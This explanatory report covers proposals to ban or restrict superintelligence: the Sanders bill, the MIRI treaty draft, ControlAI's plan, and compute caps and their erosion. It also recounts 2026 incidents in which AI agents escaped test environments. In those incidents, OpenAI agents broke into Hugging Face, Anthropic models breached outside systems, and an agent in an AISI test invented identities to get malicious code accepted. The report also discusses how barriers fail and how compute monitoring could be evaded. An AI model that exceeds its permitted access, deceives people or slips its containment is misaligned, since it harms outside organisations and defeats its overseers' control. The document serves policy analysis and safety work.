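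*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing the federal government. An earlier summary, which Sanders and Casar circulated on 3 September, covered any system that could match people across a "broad range" of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A system that only matched human performance would have fallen under the summary's definition but may escape the bill's.

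A US bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The ban on acquiring it matters because a company might otherwise buy a system from a foreign developer.

The bill would also pause work on *advanced* systems, which it defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The training run planned in the running example is 100 times that size. The Standard reports that during the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one they had not yet released. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI. People could presumably keep using models already on sale.

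The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Neither condition requires anyone to have learned how to control an advanced system. A president could end the pause by filling the department quickly and issuing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, but in the first weeks of the pause it might not yet have anyone to give such orders. If a company found a serious fault in a released model during those weeks, the ban on modification could stop it from repairing the model. Congress could fix this by exempting changes that only remove a dangerous ability.

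After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would therefore lead to a strict form of controlled development for systems short of superintelligence.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, whether they acted on their own or as decision-makers at a company. Other offenders could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and assets involved in the violation. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. These penalties would probably worry executives at a very rich company more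 than a daily fine would.

The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Trump told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Some campaigners who share the sponsors' fears also hesitate to support it. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach".

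### Treaty drafts and the limits inside them

Aaron Scher and three co-authors at MIRI wrote a model treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that stopped the race together. The draft hardly relies on a definition of superintelligence, because it forbids the large training runs that might produce one:

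- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody could spend more than 10^23 operations on *post-training*, the further training that developers give a model after its main run.
- Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and let inspectors monitor them.
- Owners of clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

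These limits are far stricter than those in the American bills. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation to train as the draft would allow. The smallest version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, took about 7 × 10^23 operations, so a developer could still build something like it under supervision. People could also keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe.

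The limit on clusters is meant to make secret training too slow to matter. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations. The limit on post-training is harder to enforce, since the same 16 chips could perform 10^23 operations in about six months. Someone with a copy of a powerful open-weight model could therefore exceed the post-training limit without owning enough hardware to have to register it.

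Scher and his co-authors would also restrict research, because better algorithms would weaken the compute limits. Their draft treaty prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as work on training one model across many small, scattered clusters. These restrictions would reach well beyond companies that want to build superintelligence. For example, a hospital researcher who found a way to use less compute to train a model that reads cancer scans might have discovered a method that also works on general-purpose models.

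According to the paper, the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it straight away, but progress in AI could weaken it. The paper also conceded that the political will did not yet exist. The countries would need ways to check on one another, and a coalition with the power to police research would raise worries about government control.

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would forbid superintelligence and some of the abilities that might lead to it. Developers could not build AI systems that could break out of their computing environment, or use AI to improve other AI systems at machine speed. The plan would also require licences for large training runs and for the data centres that carry them out. A regulator would lower the compute thresholds for licences as algorithms improved.

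The Sanders bill, the MIRI draft and ControlAI's plan all rely on resource limits, because nobody can inspect a superintelligence before it exists. A supporter of compute caps could adopt any of their limits, but the two camps differ more in their aims. For a supporter of prohibition, a compute limit exists to enforce the ban and should be lowered whenever smaller training runs become dangerous. Someone who wants only to slow development might leave the limit unchanged and accept that more capable systems will eventually be trained within it.

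### ControlAI's objection to banning data centres

Sanders also wants to stop the construction of AI data centres, which ControlAI thinks is the wrong target. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour point out that companies want superintelligence and regard data centres only as a means of getting it. A company that could not build more data centres at home could spend the money on better algorithms, use its existing ones or build new ones abroad. Foreign developers could continue anyway, and Leahy and Alfour note that China's Alibaba openly aims for superintelligence.

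Leahy and Alfour support the point about algorithms with a figure from Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI. Training GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training an equivalent model now costs about $73, nearly 600 times less. Chips also became cheaper and faster over the period, so better algorithms account for only part of the fall. Leahy and Alfour show that a construction freeze alone could not prevent superintelligence, though it could delay it.

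ControlAI also objects that a domestic freeze would be "unilateral disarmament". It distinguishes superintelligence from its *precursors*, which include chips and current AI models. Armies, scientists and businesses use these precursors, so a country that gave them up alone would become weaker. If nobody can control superintelligence, building it would not make a country stronger, because it would threaten that country as much as any other. ControlAI therefore thinks each country should ban superintelligence immediately, but restrict precursors through agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

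Banning superintelligence now and waiting for a treaty before controlling its precursors is a sensible way to reduce the disadvantage of acting first. But if officials can enforce the ban only by controlling those precursors, the country will have little means of enforcing it until there is a treaty. To enforce the treaty itself, Leahy and Alfour suggest, among other measures, export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain size. They object mainly to one country freezing construction alone, and a limit on data centres shared by many countries would fit their plan quite well.

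### Deciding what counts as superintelligence

A ban on AI that exceeds human performance in "most domains" can be hard to apply to a particular project. Suppose a new model outperforms an average adult on 80 out of 100 mental tasks but outperforms the best specialist on only 30. Whether it meets that standard depends on which people it is compared with and who chose the tasks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that GPT-6 Astra might already qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI about as capable as a person. Congress would need a more precise test before it could make violations punishable by prison.

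Other legislators have defined superintelligence differently. S. 2938, a Senate bill that would require the government to test advanced AI, includes long-term autonomous operation in its definition, according to Congress Docket. A highly capable system that only answered questions could therefore be superintelligent under the Sanders bill but not under S. 2938. S. 2938 also sets a higher threshold for advanced AI, above 10^26 operations, which is ten times the figure in the Sanders bill.

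The ability to disempower humanity is even harder to measure, partly because the only conclusive test would be to let a system try, and partly because the ability depends on the system's circumstances. A model might be able to overthrow a government if it had access to weapons, money and thousands of computers, but not if it ran on one disconnected machine.

Legislators can try to act earlier by banning systems that show warning signs. Casar said his bill would prohibit systems with *superintelligence precursor characteristics*, such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. Read literally, this would cover a chatbot that bluffs at poker and an office agent that rewrites its own settings. Stan describes a milder rule, in which self-modification is a warning sign for officials to watch for, and the sponsors' summary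 refers to supervising the removal of dangerous abilities. Developers would much prefer a rule that made them explain such behavior to one that made them withdraw the system.

ControlAI's proposed bans on precursors raise similar questions. A ban on systems that can break out of their environment would have covered the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face in July, so it might already apply to existing products. A ban on using AI to improve AI would have to distinguish a model that designs its own successor from one that helps a programmer fix a bug in training software. ControlAI tries to draw that line with the phrase "at machine speed", but companies already use AI for much of their programming and could hand over the work gradually.

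| What the law forbids | When officials could tell | Harmless work it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at most mental tasks | After testing the finished system | A safe research assistant, if anyone learned to build one |
| Being able to disempower humanity | Perhaps only after an attempt | Very little |
| Being able to deceive people | During ordinary testing | A model that plays bluffing games |
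| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Before the run | A large weather model |

The rules that officials could apply earliest are also the most likely to stop harmless work. A legislature can reduce this tradeoff by punishing people for taking a risk, whether or not harm occurs, as it does with drunk driving. The recklessness standard in the Sanders bill works somewhat like this. Even if a training run failed to produce superintelligence, a prosecutor could try to show that executives knew it might and went ahead anyway.

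Evidence of intent would be easy to find today, because several companies say publicly that they are trying to build superintelligence. They would stop saying so once the attempt was a crime. A company that was genuinely surprised by its model's capabilities might not have been reckless. The ban could still slow the work by forcing it into secrecy, because researchers like to publish and companies need to recruit them, and secrecy makes both difficult.

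### Technologies that governments gave up

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected many cases that suggest people can stop a valuable technology. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, for example, and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because few remember the weapons that were never built.

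However, governments made these decisions for different reasons. Some feared the risks or wanted to keep a treaty, but others ran short of money, fell into bureaucratic disputes or concluded that the technology would not work. A government's decision to drop a weapon because it seemed useless is weak evidence that companies would give up something they expect to be enormously profitable.

Human cloning is an encouraging precedent. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of human babies. Chinese researchers had cloned monkeys by 2018, yet nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person. But a cloned baby would give no army or company an advantage, and failures in animals had made the danger to the child obvious. AI developers can sell each improved model on the way to superintelligence, so each step towards the forbidden system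 helps fund the next. Maas lists the absence of such profitable steps among the features that made earlier restraint easier, along with public aversion and control by a single institution.

Biological weapons show how a ban can fail. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the international convention banning them came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years afterwards. The ban still did some good, since most countries obeyed it and the weapons became disreputable. But a ban on superintelligence could not tolerate the same rate of cheating if its supporters are right that a single uncontrolled system could be fatal. The nuclear record is only partly reassuring for the same reason, since most weapons programmes ended without a bomb but nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

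AI is easier to restrain than biology in one respect. A small team can grow a dangerous microbe with ordinary laboratory equipment, while the largest training runs need enormous numbers of advanced chips. As long as the most capable systems need that much hardware, uranium enrichment is a closer comparison, because it also takes large facilities and specialised machines.

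## Whether isolating an AI system works

In controlled development, a developer keeps a model isolated while finding out what it can do. A legal limit on network access would make isolation compulsory. Bostrom had to discuss isolation through thought experiments, but since July 2026 several organisations have reported that agents acted on the real internet while being tested.

### The incidents of 2026

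Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they no longer worked. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

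Ten days from break-in to disclosure is fairly quick, but there had been earlier signs. In a September letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026), the sponsor of the House superintelligence ban, cited OpenAI's admission that one of its teams had seen unauthorised communication between agents in late May. The observation did not reach the people who could have acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters published the story.

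OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, 15 outside computer systems ran a harmful program that a model had published. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

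That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed its own incident much sooner. On 28 July its security staff saw unusual traffic leaving a test system and shut down the runs within about an hour. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre the same day. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst sequence, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took unauthorised actions in about one in five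 of its 43 runs.

On 20 September, a model reached another company's chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline, according to Business Standard. The event led OpenAI to pause its frontier training.

| Where the agents acted | Began | Who noticed first | Disclosure by the organisation responsible | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and four other services | 11 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI, 21 July | Model defeated a barrier |
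| Three organisations | April | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | Misconfiguration |
| Other outside systems | January | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, September | Misconfiguration |
| A public software project | 25 July | AISI, 28 July | AISI, 4 August | Deliberate connection |
| Another company's chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI | OpenAI, late September | Misconfiguration that the model exploited |

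In most of these cases, the organisation disclosed the incident within about a week of discovering it. Discovery sometimes took much longer, up to seven months for the January incident. The list is probably incomplete, since organisations that don't search their records won't find incidents to disclose. ETV Bharat counts Google among the other companies affected.

### Why the barriers failed

Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environments. The company had told them that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that built the environments, had left a connection open. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A rule against this kind of mistake is easy to write and enforce. It would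 require someone to run an ordinary program inside the environment before each series of tests and check whether the program can reach the outside world, which takes no knowledge of the model.

AISI had connected its agents on purpose, because they needed to download tools and it wanted to know what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. A check for accidental connections would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was the decision to connect them, which AISI had judged acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit quickly enough as models improved. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October, involving web forms and a university server, also happened over connections the company had allowed.

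The law would have to specify who may approve a deliberate connection, for what purpose and to which addresses. If AISI's agents had been able to reach only a store of approved tools, they could have done much of the intended work without being able to write to strangers. But such a limit makes a test less realistic, so a tester may underestimate what the model could do for a criminal with an ordinary internet connection.

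The July breach is harder to legislate against. OpenAI had meant to seal the environment, but its models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, so a check of the settings that morning could have found nothing wrong. To guard against unknown flaws, a developer has to hire people or use other models to attack the barrier before relying on it. It also needs further barriers behind the first, and monitoring that can stop a run. A legislature can require all this, but it is harder for an inspector to confirm that these measures are good enough than to confirm that a cable is unplugged.

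The September event combined two of these causes. People had made a configuration error, and the model found and exploited it before they noticed it. A careful inspection might have caught the error in time. But as models get better at finding mistakes, each mistake people overlook becomes more dangerous, so a level of care that was adequate for last year's model may not be enough for this year's.

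### Poor engineering or an early warning

The case for blaming poor engineering is strong. Most of the incidents in the table involved a connection that people had opened or left open, and Anthropic believes that none of its four would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI had weeks of warning. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert, but it relied on general security monitoring and had no system built to monitor the test as it ran. Other industries would treat failures like these as reasons to write a safety code and make companies follow it.

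On this reading, the labs were simply careless and can improve. OpenAI's own tests of its hardened environment found weaknesses, which it says it has fixed. Defenders also have advantages over a confined system, because they choose how much software separates it from the outside and can fix a flaw before the next model arrives. If AI helps defenders find flaws faster than escaping agents can find them, isolation could improve over time.

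The breach looks more worrying in light of what the models did once they had a connection. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment means that a model pursues what its makers intend, within the limits they intend.

Anthropic moved towards the same view. In July it said its incidents were closer to an operational failure, because the models had apparently believed that the real systems they attacked were part of a simulation. It later concluded that it had trusted the models' explanations too much. Its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the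 evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, although it found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task.

In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the result because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. The improvement matters because a system with little inclination to cross a barrier will test it less, but a 30% rate is still too high to do without the barrier.

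Human vigilance also made up for weak barriers in AISI's case. The institute says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. Maintainers may not keep spotting deception as agents get better at it.

These incidents can't show which reading is right about future systems. The Hugging Face breach is the only case in the table where a model got through a barrier that had been set up as intended, and one case is too few for a trend. Both readings support a mandatory standard, so in practice they disagree only about whether it would be enough. People who blame the engineering expect it to be, while people who fear growing capability expect breaches even at developers that pass every inspection, and would want a cap or a prohibition as well.

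A regulator could learn which of them was right by watching what kinds of incident persisted under the standard. This is a reasonable plan while breaches do limited damage, but a poor one if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first system strong enough to overpower people would leave no chance to correct the mistake.

### What the undecidability proof covers

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Manuel Alfonseca and five co-authors, argues on mathematical grounds that total containment is impossible in principle. In the paper's special sense, a machine is containable if some control procedure stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a procedure would have to predict correctly whether a program will cause harm.

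Their proof borrows a famous result about computers. Some programs finish and others run forever, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, which of the two will happen. This is the *halting problem*. Alfonseca and his co-authors show that a perfect test for harm would solve it:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always answers correctly whether running program R on input D will harm people.
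2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes and does nothing harmful if T runs forever. Asking Harm about HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T finishes.
4. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

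For example, T could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. To determine whether the combined program was dangerous, the test would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unresolved since 1742. A test that worked on every program would have to determine whether T stops for every possible T.

Alfonseca and his co-authors apply the result to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that even in the best case, people judging whether the system was harmful would still have a small chance of error.

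The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that people cannot isolate a particular system. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers work with particular ones. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, they can tell that a program that prints one sentence and stops is harmless, even though no procedure can decide this for every program.

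CSER adds that engineers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. This argument is less convincing for today's agents, which routinely write and run new code. CSER also concedes that a system may be too complicated to predict in practice, even when prediction is not provably impossible.

The theorem is about prediction, which is a more important point for isolation. An engineer can put a program on a machine with no outside connection without knowing what the program will do. The proof itself relies on such isolation. In the third step, HaltHarm is harmless while T runs because, in the paper's words, a Turing machine (the mathematical model of a computer) "is isolated from the external world". The theorem therefore assumes perfect isolation and does not show whether real hardware and staff can provide it.

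Because the halting problem is undecidable, no filter can let through every harmless action and block every harmful one. A filter doesn't have to solve the halting problem if it blocks everything, or if it uses a permission list to block everything that people have not approved in advance. These filters also block harmless actions, so the system becomes less useful as the permission list gets shorter. People can also approve something dangerous by mistake.

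This gives legislators a reason to be careful about what they ask developers to prove. Developers could not comply with a statute that required a general test able to certify any AI system as harmless, but they could, with difficulty, list every connection between a system and the outside world and test each one.

### What a legal standard could require

The simplest requirement is that a system in training or testing has no outside connection unless someone has justified it. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to run cyber evaluations this way, with a connection only to the model itself, and to check the isolation before each evaluation. AISI also no longer allows internet access by default. After the July breach, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work separately before restoring it. A law could require the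 same review in advance, with a written record of why each connection is needed, who approved it and when the approval expires.

The rule would have to cover more than the big developers. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in environments that a contractor had built, and AISI is a government institute. The FRONTIER Act applies its duties to developers, so a similar law would not cover a public body that connected a dangerous model to the internet. A statute could place the duty on whoever operates the test environment, and require developers to check that their contractors comply before giving them a model with its safeguards switched off.

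Independent testing should include attempts to break the barrier. Anthropic recommends that evaluators first have the model probe its own environment, offline and under close supervision, ideally inside a second barrier. This is sensible, but Cohen's worry applies here too, since a model that aimed to escape later would have a reason to report no weaknesses now. The tester should therefore also use other models and human experts. If the barrier holds, the test shows only that these attackers failed in the time they had, so the developer should have to repeat it for each more capable model.

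Outsiders also need enough freedom to investigate after something goes wrong. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs of late May. In a September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected to reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. Anthropic's agreement with METR is voluntary but broader, covering records from outside the period of the incidents and access to employees, who may share confidential information. A statute could let the investigator decide which records and dates matter, while protecting trade secrets and details that would help attackers.

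Legislators have worked most on requiring prompt reporting. But neither the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline nor the AI Kill Switch Act's 15 days would have helped much with Anthropic's April incident, because the company didn't learn of it until July. Casar complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and whose job it was to read them, and got no answer. A reporting law would work better if it required every operator to keep such logs, review them within days and report even failed attempts to cross a barrier. OpenAI would then have had to tell a regulator about any such attempts its staff saw in May, several weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face.

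## How long limits on computing power stay effective

A legislature would have to revisit a compute cap because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Developers similarly have to test their isolation measures again for each more capable model. As *algorithmic efficiency* grows, a cap that rules out a dangerous system this year may permit it a few years later. Cheaper chips and training spread over many sites make the cap easier to break, but they don't change what it allows.

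### What a fixed cap permits later

Let g be the factor by which efficiency grows in a year. If g is 3, a developer needs only a third as much compute each year to match a given model. After t years, a cap of C operations permits whatever this many operations permit today:

C × g^t

If g is 3, a cap of 10^25 operations will allow models in one year that are as capable as those using 3 × 10^25 operations today, and in two years models as capable as those using 9 × 10^25 today. The company in the running example plans to use 10^27 operations, a hundred times the cap. An equally capable model will fit under the cap once g^t reaches 100, which takes log 100 ÷ log g years, or about 4.2.

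The answer is very sensitive to g, and nobody knows g well.

### Why the estimates of efficiency differ

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 3 each year. Anson Ho and co-authors derived this in 2024 from 231 language models dating from 2012 to 2023, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) recounts. They studied only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, not the later training that turns it into an assistant or an agent.

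Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute raises capability when a developer keeps its methods fixed, and attributed the rest of the leading models' progress to better methods. Their central estimate was that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 6 each year, with a range from 1 to 50 across the Llama generations. At the central estimate, capability would have risen by about 0.3 points a year on their scale even if training compute had stayed the same. The leading models improved by 0.55 points a year, so freezing compute would have removed less than half of the progress.

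MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, examines how quickly other developers can match a capability that somebody has already reached. For each of several capability levels, Scher fitted a trend line to the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most. For example, a Qwen model from China's Alibaba outperformed an older Qwen model seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40-fold a year.

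Scher's individual lines ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, so the headline figures are uncertain. A critic on the forum LessWrong argued that newer models may have been trained more on test-like questions, and that many use more compute on each answer. But the critic agreed that 3-fold a year was too low for this kind of progress. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

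The lowest recent figure for efficiency growth, 1.57-fold a year, comes from an experiment by Patel and Han (2026). In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they trained small models using published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They used at most 10^19 operations per model, a millionth of 10^25, and did not test synthetic data or reinforcement learning, which leading companies rely on heavily.

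In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviews most of this evidence and calls it "pretty shoddy". He guesses that the figure for all stages of training together is 10, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50.

| g | Source | What it measures | Years until 10^25 permits what 10^27 permits now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han | Small models, public methods and data | 10.2 |
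| 3 | Ho and co-authors, 2024 | Pre-training only | 4.2 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Progress among leading models | 2.6 |
| 10 | Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All stages of training | 2.0 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | Matching a level already reached | 1.7 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | Matching a level already reached | 1.1 |

The right figure depends on the cap's purpose. If legislators want to stop others from reproducing today's best model, the catch-up rates fit best, because followers already know such a model can be built and may be able to train on its outputs. A cap of 10^25 would then last perhaps one to two years.

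If legislators use a worldwide cap to prevent any system more capable than those that exist, followers will have no stronger model to copy. Epoch AI notes that copying makes existing abilities cheaper to obtain but does not add higher ones. The lower rates are therefore a better guide to how long the cap would last, which might be several years.

### Cheaper chips and longer answers

Cheaper chips reduce the cost of breaking a cap. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^27 operations would cost about $1.4 billion in rent at 40% utilisation, which few organisations can afford. If better methods triple training efficiency each year, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a quarter years, in line with the range that Sastry and colleagues give, an equally capable model would cost about $1.2 million five years later. A great many organisations could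 afford that. Better methods alone would cut the cost 243-fold, and cheaper chips would cut it less than fivefold.

A cap on training compute does not count the compute a developer uses after training. *Reasoning models*, for example, work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and a co-author estimated in 2025 that the early ones gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute.

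Longer answers cost more, which limits how far developers can use them to make up for less training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can make a model about ten times cheaper to run by spending ten to a hundred times more compute on training. A developer under a training cap would want to do the reverse, training less and paying more for each answer. That might make a free chatbot too expensive to offer, but it would do little to deter a criminal. Scher cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattack code for about $24 per success.

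### Copying and improving existing models

Distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, can save much of the compute needed for training. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, a larger language model, with 3% of its training compute. If the same ratio held for today's models, a developer limited to 10^25 operations could produce a near-copy of a model that took more than 3 × 10^26 to train.

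Aguirre's rule counts the compute used to train a larger model toward the total for a smaller model trained on its answers. The rule is fairly easy to apply when one company builds both models. But a developer might buy access to a competitor's model through many accounts and train on its answers. A regulator would then have to find out where the training data came from and how much compute the competitor had used.

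Distillation also makes a capability cheaper to use. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses an estimate that, excluding the effect of hardware prices, running a model of a given standard has become about three times more efficient each year. It attributes most of this gain to distillation.

A cap on new training cannot restrict open-weight models that developers have already published, and people can still improve those models through post-training and better ways of using them. A 2023 study by Tom Davidson and co-authors found that a single such technique usually improved a model as much as training it with 5 to 30 times more compute. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1. A technique in that range could make it as capable as a model trained with 2 × 10^26 to 10^27 operations. The real gain would probably be smaller, because Meta had already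 applied many such techniques before publishing the model.

### Training across many small sites

The chips in a large training run normally sit close together because they constantly exchange data. Researchers are developing methods that need less communication, so that separate sites can train one model over the internet. These methods don't reduce the total number of operations, so a run above the cap is still illegal, but inspectors looking for a huge data centre might miss it.

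MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 40% utilisation, one cluster of that size performs about 2 × 10^23 operations a year. Five of them could reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 in a year, and 50 could reach 10^25, if dividing the work between them didn't slow it down. But slow connections would leave some chips idle, so anyone evading the limit would need more clusters or more time.

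Developers have already trained fairly large models over the internet. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites a group that pre-trained a 72-billion-parameter model on computers whose owners did not have to trust one another. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. He concedes that a competent adversary might disguise the transfers, which would leave detection to intelligence agencies.

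### *The Closing Window*

*The Closing Window* (August 2026), by MIRI researcher Peter Barnett, is about governments that do not want to stop AI development now but might want to later. Barnett defines the *option to restrain AI development* as the continued ability of major governments to impose sufficient restrictions if they come to believe that further frontier development poses unacceptable risks.

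Barnett assumes they would use a system like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, with a limit on training compute, monitored clusters and restrictions on research. They would also track new chips from the factory and let other countries check their compliance. People could keep using existing models, because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous.

Barnett calls a model *catastrophically dangerous* if it, or a modified version of it, could cause a catastrophe directly or substantially help to build another model that would. He wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model, since they could never be sure of getting rid of it. Developers make many copies during ordinary training, and the leading open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, so no country could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would also have to watch very small clusters,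 since a few chips could run the finished model.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could remove the option of limiting computing power or make it much harder to use, and rates how difficult each would be to reverse.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new methods, including greater use of inference; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can run without human help |
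| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; distributed training; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change, such as a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; the political influence of AI companies; countries' refusal to allow inspections; weak deterrence |

Some of the factors that weaken limits on computing power make others worse. For instance, better algorithms matter more when governments have lost track of many chips, because each hidden cluster can use them to train a more capable model.

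*The Closing Window* gives no date by which governments must act. Barnett says the field cannot identify points of no return in advance, so governments may recognise one only after passing it. His most specific statements about timing are that algorithmic efficiency improves somewhere between 3-fold and 60-fold a year, and that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require limits on research.

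The erosion formula shows how wide that range is. A cluster of 16 H100s performs about a five-thousandth of 10^27 operations in a year. If g is 3, such a cluster could train a model that matches today's 10^27-operation model nearly eight years from now, and if g is 60, about two years from now. After that, a system that left clusters of that size unmonitored could not prevent people from training such models.

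Barnett recommends that governments start now to:

- find existing chips, require location trackers that owners cannot switch off in new ones, and steer small buyers towards cloud services;
- keep chip production concentrated by restricting exports of manufacturing equipment;
- develop monitors that can distinguish training from inference and resist tampering by a government;
- make developers report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and stocks of hardware, and protect employees who raise concerns;
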